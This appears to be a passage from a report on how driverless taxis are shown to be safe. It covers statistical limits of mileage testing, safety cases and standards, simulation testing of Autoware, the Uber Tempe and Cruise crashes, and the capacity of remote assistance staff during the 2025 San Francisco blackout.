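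They then asked whether engineers could avoid the problem by finding bugs, fixing them and projecting the trend forward. In one earlier experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as testers removed bugs. A flight control system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure chance of about 3 in a million billion per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years because so few inputs would trigger it (the match with the figure above is a coincidence). For the other five programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

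Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs slowly. If a system received one input a day and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, they could finish testing in about 16 months. Flight controls handle inputs too quickly for this to work, and somebody also has to check that each answer is right.

Redundancy could also reduce the testing needed, but only if engineers have evidence that the redundant programs fail independently. If two separately written programs each failed once in 100,000 hours, and their failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers who work from the same specification may make the same mistake, causing both programs to fail together in a common-cause failure. Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could establish independence at such low rates, because the joint failures that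 would disprove it are as rare as the failures the test was meant to measure.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) also argued that testing cannot confirm such rates in advance. In Bayesian reasoning, analysts start from a prior belief and update it as evidence arrives. If an engineer starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible, and then watches a system run for *T* hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *T* / (*T* + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%, and the engineer would need evidence of another kind to be as confident about a billion.

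Standards writers have accepted much of this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most critical software but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Scheduled airlines are remarkably safe, as Strigini (2025) acknowledges, but they established that record after the aircraft entered service. He recalls his colleague Bev Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned its one-in-a-billion requirement for computerised flight controls into "a claimed fact". Strigini advises stating the argument formally, which usually leads to a more modest claim and shows what evidence is still missing.

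### What can supplement miles

Analysts can count crashes and injuries, which are far more common than deaths. In the 2013 figures, there were about 71 reported injuries and 174 reported crashes for every death. Kalra and Paddock show that counting these events greatly reduces the mileage needed to demonstrate safety.

| What the fleet must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
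| No worse than human drivers, with no events at all (95% confidence) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (95% confidence, 80% chance of passing) | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

Peter Bishop, of the safety consultancy Adelard, supported this approach in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle* (Bishop, 2016), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. He reasoned that seat belts and airbags will still prevent crashes from becoming fatal when there is no driver. This assumes that a given number of crashes will lead to the same number of deaths as before. But seat belts and airbags don't protect pedestrians, so a system that avoided hundreds of minor collisions but occasionally failed to detect someone at night would have a poor record on deaths despite an excellent crash record. Injuries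 are therefore a closer proxy for deaths than crashes are. Crashes are also reported unevenly. One estimate cited in the RAND study would double the human crash rate, from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles, by including unreported crashes.

Bayesian methods are a second way to reduce the mileage, because they count earlier evidence. If engineers can justify treating what they already know about a taxi as equivalent to 100 million miles without a death, they need only another 175 million to reach the usual target. This assumes that the earlier evidence applies to this taxi in this place.

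Jang proposes a version of this for insurers, who must set a price when a fleet enters a new city. The method combines a city's own crash record with those of other cities, giving more weight to the local record as miles accumulate. In the four cities studied, the local record received a weight between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from elsewhere. Predictions for cities with no record depended heavily on the prior. With a standard, loose prior they ranged over several orders of magnitude, and Jang chose a tighter one. That choice is reasonable for setting a premium, but a regulator would want to know how much the reassuring answer depended on it.

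Simulation can produce dangerous situations far more often than real roads do. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for outside assessors that fills a virtual road network with simulated drivers and makes their risky manoeuvres more frequent. The method then scales down the crash count to avoid exaggerating the danger. If sharp cut-ins happen a hundred times more often in the simulation than in reality, each crash that follows one counts as a hundredth of a crash.

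The correction works only if the simulated traffic is realistic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the designers believed, the test will give half the true crash rate for cut-ins. The correction also can't account for a situation that nobody put into the simulation, such as a flooded underpass. Liu and colleagues limit their test to driving decisions in a system that is otherwise working properly, so sensor and computer faults have to be tested by other methods. They pair the test with basic driving exercises, citing a finding that over 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened in ordinary conditions. A programme that tested only for unusual dangers could miss these crashes.

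### What a software update does to old miles

All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging system, but companies keep changing the software. Jang describes each release as an abrupt change in the risk, which makes Waymo's mid-2023 and mid-2024 software two different risks to insure. A human driver's habits change more slowly.

Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, but only 20 million of them on the current software release. If all the miles count in full, the company can claim to match the average human driver. If only the miles on the current release count, the company can use the zero-event formula to claim a rate of no more than 15 deaths per 100 million miles, almost 14 times the human rate in 2013. The first estimate is probably much closer to the truth, since most updates change a small part of the software and engineers intend them as improvements.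 But a repair can introduce a new fault, which the update then spreads to every vehicle in the fleet.

To count miles driven on earlier software as evidence for an update, a company must argue that the update has not made anything worse. It can run both versions through recorded drives and simulated scenarios and examine every difference, although this will miss faults that the scenarios do not trigger. Statisticians can also estimate how much risk has varied between past releases and discount the older miles accordingly, as Jang's model does. This assumes that the next release will resemble the previous ones, which a complete redesign might not. The model also allows a release's performance to vary between cities, because software developed mainly in Phoenix may do worse in San Francisco.

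In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, early deployment saves the most lives because the cars improve quickly, which means frequent changes to the software. Each change makes it harder to collect the long, consistent record that RAND's other study, *Driving to Safety*, requires. Waymo faces a smaller version of this problem on California's freeways. Once it has corrected how its taxis handle construction zones, its earlier freeway miles will still be useful evidence about merging and lane-keeping, but not about construction zones.

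## Building the safety case before the safety driver leaves

Before a company removes its safety drivers, it has to build its safety case from simulations, track tests, engineering analysis and supervised driving. If the case is set out clearly, a reviewer can look for its weak points.

### A small case about pedestrians at night

A safety case starts with a top claim about a particular system, use and setting. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) gives Waymo's top claim, which is that its driverless taxi service poses no unreasonable risk. Nobody can test a claim that broad directly, so engineers divide it into narrower ones, such as "this taxi yields to pedestrians at night".

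Suppose the taxi drives at up to 45 mph on lit city streets. If it brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 29 metres to stop, plus 20 metres for every second before it starts braking. Engineers might support the claim like this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors detect a person 100 metres away in the dark | Track tests with dummies in dark clothing | Real people are as easy to detect as the dummies |
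| The software predicts where the person will walk | Replays of recorded night drives | People cross at crosswalks |
| The car decides to yield | Thousands of simulated crossings | Simulated pedestrians move like real ones |
| The car stops within 50 metres of deciding to brake | Braking tests | The company maintains the brakes and tyres |
| If a sensor fails, the car notices and slows down | Engineers disconnect each sensor in turn | Sensors fail one at a time |

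The taxi should have twice the distance it needs to stop, but the assumption in the second row is false because people also cross in the middle of the block. Software built on that assumption may detect someone 100 metres away and predict that they will stay out of the taxi's path. The taxi would then brake too late, even though its sensors and brakes work as the evidence shows. More braking tests would not reveal the problem, but a reviewer could find it by asking how the engineers checked each assumption and what would happen if it were wrong.

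The case should also include counter-evidence, such as failed tests, complaints and near misses. A test car swerving around someone crossing mid-block would count against the assumption, even if nobody was hurt. Developers have a motive to leave such events out. Favarò and colleagues, who work for Waymo, acknowledge that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias, and say publishing their approach should reduce the concern.

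### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262 deals with faults in hardware and software. For the night-time claim, engineers following it would ask what happens if a camera fails or a computer corrupts a distance reading. A taxi could meet this standard and still be dangerous, for example if its software works as designed but the design does not account for people crossing mid-block. ISO 21448 deals with this kind of harm, which occurs when nothing has broken.

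UL 4600 covers the safety case and gives assessors methods for judging it as a whole. Favarò and colleagues, who cited ISO/TS 5083 in 2023 when it was still a draft, describe it as part of an effort to make the final decision more formal. The developer states an acceptance criterion, such as hitting pedestrians no more often than an attentive driver would, and a validation target, the measured value that would show the taxi meets the criterion.

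Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan, whose simulation method the previous section described, also list ISO 34502, on scenario-based testing, and ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles. They object that existing standards focus on whether the vehicle's functions work and don't sufficiently cover how it behaves in traffic. For example, a car with perfect sensors can still linger in another driver's blind spot.

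### Why learned perception is hard to check

Safety engineers traditionally write a requirement, identify the part of the design that meets it and test that part. This works for a requirement such as "the brakes reach full pressure within a fifth of a second". But it works badly for "detect every pedestrian", because nobody can list every way a pedestrian might look, whether in a wheelchair, in fancy dress or half hidden behind a van.

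Developers therefore train a neural network on many examples. The network recognises people using millions of numerical settings, none of which corresponds to a requirement about wheelchairs. It may detect one wheelchair but miss another in different light, and retraining it to correct one mistake can change its responses in other situations. Engineers can require it to detect a certain percentage of the people in a test collection, but they then need to show that the collection resembles the streets.

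*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a change in design that makes checking harder still. Older systems have separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and engineers can inspect what each passes to the next. In an end-to-end system, one network turns camera images into steering and acceleration. Tesla adopted this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written code. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that such systems handle rare situations better because they learn from so much driving. Even if that is right, an assessor has fewer intermediate outputs to inspect. When the car fails to yield to a pedestrian, it may be hard to tell whether it missed the person, misjudged their path or chose the wrong response.

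### Simulation, tracks and supervised miles

If assessors cannot check a network piece by piece, they have to test how the whole car behaves. They can run thousands of variations in simulation, but the results are useful only if the simulated people and sensors are realistic. Track tests use a real car. They take time to set up, so there are few of them, and the dummy used in place of a child moves more predictably than a child would. Supervised driving exposes the car to real streets and weather. However, dangerous situations are rare, and the safety driver often intervenes before anyone can see what the car would have done.

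Developers can check simulation, track tests and road data against one another. If a car brakes later on the track than in simulation, the simulation needs correcting. Recorded road traffic can also show whether the simulated drivers behave realistically.

The Michigan study shows what an outside assessor can learn from simulation and track tests. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system widely used in research, without relying on knowledge of its internal workings. They simulated Mcity, the university's test facility, as an urban setting with a 30 mph limit, in daytime and without rain. They bypassed the perception software and gave Autoware the exact positions of everything around it, so they were testing only its decisions.

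Their competency test resembles a driving examination. Its 14 exercises represent the types of crash that made up 63% of those reported in the surrounding county in 2021. For each exercise, the team varied the conditions using data on human driving. In the cut-in exercise, for instance, another car moves into Autoware's lane at gaps and relative speeds drawn from 11,701 recorded cut-ins. The team graded each case by how hard Autoware would have to brake compared with human drivers, and left out cases that were trivial or impossible to survive. They ran every case three times, and a single collision meant failing the exercise.

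Autoware passed six exercises, including following another car, obeying a traffic light and yielding to people at a crosswalk. It failed the other eight.

| Exercise failed | Tests that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Person crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle straying into Autoware's lane | 71% |
| Another vehicle turning left | 56% |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 46% |
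| Turning right | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 3% |
| Turning left across traffic | 3% |

The individual collision rates are more useful than the score of 6 out of 14, which counts 3% and 79% as the same result. In the two pedestrian exercises, Autoware hit nobody in 150 runs at a crosswalk but hit most of the people who crossed elsewhere, even though it had their exact positions. A safety case that relied on the crosswalk results would have missed these collisions.

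The team also assumes that a car that passes one test case will handle similar ones. In their worked example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. This assumption makes testing practical, but learned software may not behave so consistently.

The driving test puts the car in continuous traffic, where unscripted dangerous situations can arise. The team gave each simulated driver a small chance of failing to notice a nearby vehicle for a while. They adjusted these errors until the simulated human crash rate was 2.93 per million miles, close to the real Michigan rate of 3.00. The simulator then made risky manoeuvres more frequent and scaled down the crash count, as described earlier. At each dangerous moment, it changed only the vehicle most likely to cause a crash.

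Liu and colleagues estimated from about 3,500 laps that Autoware would crash 0.00301 times per mile, which is about once every 330 miles, or 1,000 times the human rate. The test also revealed faults that the exercises had not. Autoware sometimes got stuck in one small roundabout after another car edged in, and its developers fixed this fault when the team reported it. It also stopped at a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction software ignored traffic signals.

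The team then used the method on the real track. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 passed ten tests at about 20 mph against a dummy car and a dummy child. These results are encouraging but weak evidence. If the tests had been a random sample, a car that failed a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. Autoware, driving a real Lincoln among virtual cars, crashed on the track too.

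Liu and colleagues did not test Waymo's system, and they say that Autoware may not match systems like it, so their results don't show that commercial taxis crash 1,000 times as often as people. The study shows that an outsider can find serious faults without a company's source code. But it doesn't show that a commercial taxi that passed the same tests would be safe at night, in rain, or when it had to detect the pedestrian with its own cameras.

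### The safety driver as a safeguard

On public roads, a safety driver is supposed to make up for the faults that earlier tests missed. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

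| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Car continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | Car continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then repeatedly switching between vehicle and unknown object | Car continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Car continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | Software planned to steer around her |
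| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Software suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path | Alert sounded as the software began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | Safety driver took the wheel |

The sensors first detected Herzberg more than 100 metres away, far enough for the car to stop. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from crosswalks. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of harm, which can occur without any malfunction.

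Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The safety driver was supposed to act during that second, but the car did not alert her. If the strongest braking the software allowed could not prevent a crash after the delay, the car slowed only gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

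That left the safety driver as the main protection. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. According to the NTSB, she was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up 1 second before it. Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

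The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Bainbridge had warned about this kind of monitoring work 35 years earlier. The NTSB also blamed Uber for failing to supervise its safety drivers or guard against complacency. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the staff in each test car from two people to one. Its test programme therefore depended on the false assumption that one person would keep watching.

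Eight years later, crashes involving another Uber partner suggest that safety drivers remain an unreliable safeguard. In May 2026, federal regulators opened an investigation into Avride, whose taxis carry Uber passengers in Dallas. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety driver in the driver's seat. Cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead and struck stationary objects. Avride replied that most of the crashes happened at low speed and that other road users triggered many of them, according to Carrier Management (2026). Jones, in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, notes that only one report mentions a safety driver trying to intervene.

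The other drivers may have been inattentive, or may have had no time to react. Avride's recall of 223 vehicles in August supports the second explanation for some of the crashes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the company says its cars could move sideways so abruptly that the driver had "inadequate time to intervene effectively". The report lists 21 incidents, five more than the investigation covered when it opened. Avride says it had corrected the manoeuvres by late April, and it has since added a warning for the driver. But lack of time is a less convincing explanation when a car hits something stationary that an attentive driver could have seen from a distance.

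Test staff can also be hurt in the crashes they are supposed to prevent. The safety driver in Tempe was not injured. NHTSA records one alleged minor injury in the Avride crashes but does not say who was hurt. A company that reports only harm to passengers and the public would omit injuries to its own test staff.

### Why intervention counts mislead

Companies also use safety drivers to measure progress, by counting how often the drivers take over. The count can fall because the software is improving, but also because the drivers have become more trusting, the routes are easier or the company has changed its instructions. Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. A company that told drivers to take over whenever they felt uneasy would record far more interventions with the same software.

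Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles. At the first, cautious drivers intervene 50 times, but only one of those interventions prevents a crash. At the second, drivers intervene five times and prevent three crashes. The second company has a tenth as many interventions, but without drivers its cars would have crashed three times as often.

The count also omits every danger the driver missed. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. The NTSB found 37 earlier crashes and incidents in about 18 months of Uber's testing, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Neither the repeated drives nor the crash record made it obvious that the software could not handle a pedestrian crossing mid-block.

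The crash rate of a supervised fleet is a poor measure of driverless safety because it reflects the software and the driver together. If safety drivers prevent half the crashes the software would otherwise cause, removing them doubles the crash rate, and if they prevent nine in ten, the rate rises tenfold. Engineers can try to separate the software's performance from the driver's by replaying each intervention in simulation and letting the software continue alone. This gives a more useful estimate than a raw count, but it depends on how the simulated road users react and leaves out dangers that nobody noticed.

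### Deciding that the person can leave

Waymo describes its decision process in unusual detail. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out 12 criteria that the company applies to each proposed combination of software, hardware and vehicle for a particular use. They include criteria for engineering work, such as hazard analysis and cybersecurity, and for driving, such as obeying traffic rules and not getting stranded among fast-moving traffic.

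Two of the criteria compare the taxi with human drivers. In the first, engineers simulate conflicts that other road users start and compare the taxi's response with that of a modelled driver who is sober and looking at the danger. This partly avoids the difficulty of measuring how often real sober drivers crash. The second compares the taxi's predicted crash rate, at each level of severity, with a rate derived from human crash data. The prediction combines actual collisions with simulated replays of near misses. A separate review gathers notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists from all the criteria, so a good overall crash rate should not hide a problem with pedestrians.

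Waymo's reviewers weigh the results together instead of adding them into one score. Favarò and colleagues say this is necessary because no single method covers every risk and nobody can yet calculate a reliable total. The reviewers then make a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board, which gives final approval, according to a presentation by the company's Trent Victor. Once the taxis are in service, Waymo checks its predictions against what happens on the road.

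This is a much better basis for removing a driver than an intervention count, but outsiders can judge only the method. The 2025 paper leaves out Waymo's targets, and the 2023 paper is, in its own words, "a methods paper, not a results paper", so readers can learn what Waymo measures but not what score would stop a launch. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to decide that a system is ready.

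Tesla took a different route, starting its Austin pilot in June 2025 with a monitor in the passenger seat and staff watching remotely, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. This was already a weaker safeguard than a safety driver, because someone in the passenger seat does not have normal access to the wheel and pedals. NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026) reports that Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or brake pedal. If a company loses confidence in its software, it can put a driver back in a conventional car the next day, but it would have to take a Cybercab off the road or fit new controls. The case for the software therefore needs to be stronger before a Cybercab enters service.

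Both companies collect the evidence themselves and decide whether it is good enough, subject to whatever permission the government requires. Developers have the most data and understand their systems best, but they also lose money every month that a driver stays in the car. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that companies testing automated vehicles on public roads be required to submit safety self-assessments to NHTSA, and that the agency evaluate them continually (NHTSA, 2020). Waymo has proposed that manufacturers certify their own safety cases as a first step.

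Self-assessment works only if somebody inside the company has the authority and independence to say no. Uber's testing unit in Tempe had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, according to Fortune. An outside tester like the Michigan team has no stake in the launch date, but sees only how the car behaves in the tests the team chooses. A reviewer with access to the safety case can also question the company's assumptions, if the company has written them down.

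## Stopping safely and getting help from remote staff

Once a taxi has no safety driver, its safety case needs evidence that the taxi can carry out every step of a stop by itself and that remote staff can deal with what happens next.

### From fault to recovery

Suppose mud covers the front sensor of a taxi travelling at 50 km/h on a city street. The ADS first has to detect the problem. It can easily detect a sensor that sends nothing, but a dirty one may keep sending plausible data with some objects missing. An unfamiliar situation can be harder to detect, because software can misread a scene without flagging any uncertainty.

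The taxi then slows down, with a poorer view of the road than usual. If it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 7 seconds and 48 metres to stop. Meanwhile the ADS has to choose a stopping place, ideally a gap at the kerb away from hydrants, bus stops and driveways. If it cannot confirm with the remaining sensors that the gap is empty, the taxi may have to stop in its lane. Once stopped, the taxi turns on its hazard lights and contacts the company, whose staff may suggest a way out or send someone to drive or tow it away.

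Stopping in the lane may do little harm on a quiet street, but on a fast road the driver behind may not react in time. On a railway crossing, the taxi would be in the path of a train that may need a kilometre to stop. A taxi that stops in front of a fire engine may protect its own passengers but endanger the people waiting for the firefighters. In these cases the taxi needs to keep moving slowly until it is out of the way, so it needs backup sensors, brakes and computers that can keep it driving a little longer.

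A final state can be called a minimal risk condition and still be unsafe. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that SAE's definition does not require the least risky option. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, calls for SAE to set a minimum standard for such stops. Smith says a taxi that pauses in live traffic to wait for advice, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3, even if nobody is in it.

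### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Koopman combined the two firms' findings into a timeline.

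| Seconds from the taxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crossed the taxi's lane while the taxi accelerated towards the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her |
| −0.78 | She entered the taxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead; immediate braking would have avoided contact |
| 0 | The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its software classified the crash as a side impact |
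| 1.78 | The taxi stopped with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected to its video and audio |
| 5.8 | The ADS responded to a slipping wheel by slowing to a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi came to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

The taxi paused for a twentieth of a second before moving again. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the ADS had misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her, and the car's own location. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. As in Tempe, the system was not designed to handle what happened. Without the wheel slip, the taxi might have dragged her for 30 metres.

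Cruise can fairly blame the Nissan's driver, who fled, for the first collision, but that does not excuse the taxi's pull-over. Exponent acknowledged that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The woman's legs were visible to one of the taxi's cameras throughout.

Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its taxis to clear the road quickly because the city had complained so often about stranded ones. He recommends that after a collision a taxi wait briefly for remote staff and not move until the company knows where everyone is, including anyone under the car. This is good advice because, in Cruise's case, the wait would have held up traffic only briefly, and staff had live pictures within five seconds.

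Staff also have to understand what they see and act on it. Cruise's remote workers, contractors in Arizona, saw the woman on the bonnet but described the crash as a minor collision. Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise called the emergency services, and a bystander made the first call two minutes after the crash. More than six hours passed before anyone at Cruise clearly stated in an internal message that the car had moved with her underneath.

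Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. A third report, a month after the crash, included it, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reviews show Cruise in the best possible light, but even by their account the fallback made the woman's injuries worse.

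### Advising a car and driving one

A Waymo taxi at a traffic light with no power may use remote assistance to confirm that it can proceed. A worker answers after looking at the camera images, but the ADS still controls when the car goes and monitors crossing traffic. In remote driving, by contrast, the worker controls the car directly, so every delay in the video or the commands affects how it moves.

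Companies differ on whether remote staff may drive their taxis. Waymo says its remote staff do not steer or drive them, although its Event Response Team, which handles crashes, can move a stopped taxi, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph, TechSpot reports.

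Tesla disclosed this to Edward Markey, a US senator who wrote to seven companies in February 2026 about their remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) summarizes their answers, including how long a signal takes to travel between car and worker. The table shows how far a car moving at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) would travel while a picture reached the worker and a command came back. It assumes the same delay each way unless the company gave two figures.

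| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, average | 100 to 140 | 3 to 4 metres |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | 4 metres |
| Motional | 300 to the worker, 80 back | 5 metres |
| Nuro | 200 | 6 metres |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 | 7 metres |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 | 9 metres |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 | 14 metres |

A remote driver who took another second to react would add 14 metres to each figure. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's limit of 10 mph is sensible because a car at that speed covers only 4.5 metres in a second. However, Tesla did not disclose how long its delays are.

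These distances matter much less for remote assistance, because the ADS can brake without waiting for the worker. However, the worker's answer may be out of date. A cyclist may have entered a junction half a second after the worker saw it was clear, so the ADS has to check the road again before acting on the answer. Queues cause longer delays. A two-minute wait for a free worker is 240 times as long as a half-second round trip.

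### Whether remote staff provide oversight

Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for about 3,000 taxis in early 2026, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Human Progress argues that this ratio shows Waymo's cars handle most situations alone. It contrasts the ratio with China's, where regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

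A short calculation supports that argument. If each request took a minute and the 70 workers never rested, they could answer 4,200 requests an hour, or 1.4 for each taxi. They therefore could not be secretly driving the fleet, or even watching it. A safety driver watches one car and can act before the automation detects a problem, whereas a remote worker usually sees a car only after the ADS has asked for help or detected a crash. In the Cruise case, staff joined when the taxi was already pulling over.

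Remote staff can also introduce errors. All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, yet a Waymo passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Smith raises the opposite problem, that a car may reject everything its remote staff suggest and stay stuck. Designers have to make the car reject bad advice but accept good advice that conflicts with its own assessment. This is difficult because the car needs help when that assessment is uncertain.

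Markey's office also criticises Waymo for employing staff abroad. Waymo has remote assistance centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Half of its remote assistance workers are overseas, and they must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Knowledge of American road rules is clearly relevant to the job. Distance is a weaker objection, since the extra tenth of a second each way rarely matters to a car waiting for advice, and the worker in the school bus case was in Michigan, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

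Waymo (2026) says it checks workers' driving and criminal records, tests them for drugs, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition. These checks help it choose suitable people, but they do not measure how often those people give the right answer. Test results would measure this, especially if the tests included some scenes in which the correct answer was to refuse. A regulator would also want to know how often cars request help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey.

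Changing Lanes, a newsletter on transport, argues that remote assistance is neither new nor scandalous. That is fair, and a company that used no remote staff would leave more passengers stranded. But a safety case should rely on these workers mainly to get stopped cars moving again. If it relies on them to prevent a dangerous manoeuvre, the company has to show that the car will alert them in time and that someone will be free to respond.

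### When every car asks at once

A small remote staff can serve many cars because the cars usually need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 taxis asks for help once every two hours, and each request takes a worker one minute. The company receives 25 requests a minute, so on average 25 of its 70 workers are busy. If the requests are independent, more than 40 workers will rarely be busy at once, so 70 seem like enough on an ordinary day.

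Suppose that a power cut darkens the traffic lights in one city, and 829 taxis there ask for help at the same time. The other 2,171 taxis still need about 18 workers, which leaves 52 for the blackout. Those 52 workers need 16 minutes to answer every taxi once. If each taxi drives for five minutes, reaches another dark light and asks again, the queue never clears. Each taxi gets an answer every 16 minutes, drives for 5 and spends the other 11 standing still. At any moment, about 570 taxis are stationary, many of them at junctions.

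San Francisco experienced a milder version of this on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that 829 of its taxis operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The taxis coped with the first dark traffic signals, but at about 5 pm their requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual volume. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

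During those 11 hours, the taxis made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. Many taxis must have stopped more than once, although some news reports described 1,500 stranded taxis. After more than 96% of the stops, the taxi drove on by itself, and after the rest, somebody had to retrieve it. Waymo says that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, and that staff may not have been needed every time. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

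Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith suggests that poor management of the queue can make delays worse than a shortage of workers alone would. Some taxis in San Francisco blocked others, so staff would have had to free the taxi at the front first. If they answered requests in the order they arrived, they might have released a car that was still blocked.

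In the worked example, hiring more workers would help but would be expensive. At the old Chinese ratio of one worker to three cars, the 829 taxis would have 276 workers, who could answer the first wave of requests in three minutes and keep up afterwards. But a fleet of 3,000 would need 1,000 workers on duty instead of 70. Making the cars request help less often would be cheaper. If they requested it at only one dark signal in ten, requests in the blackout area would settle at about 16 a minute, which 52 workers could easily handle.

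Waymo has mainly chosen to reduce requests to remote staff. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, so that its taxis ask for fewer confirmations there. A sudden rise in these requests also triggers an internal alert. More taxis will cross junctions with failed traffic lights without a human check, so Waymo needs evidence that those checks rarely caught mistakes. In the Cruise crash, by contrast, the taxi should have waited. Companies have to decide for each situation whether waiting for a person is safer than carrying on.

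The blackout fix does not cover every cause of a mass stoppage. On 4 July 2026, crowds and traffic at San Francisco's fireworks left more than 30 Waymo taxis stuck in the only parking area for the show, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). A larger disaster might cut off remote help altogether. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the December outage also knocked out mobile networks. An earthquake could do the same and also make every road unfamiliar to the taxis.

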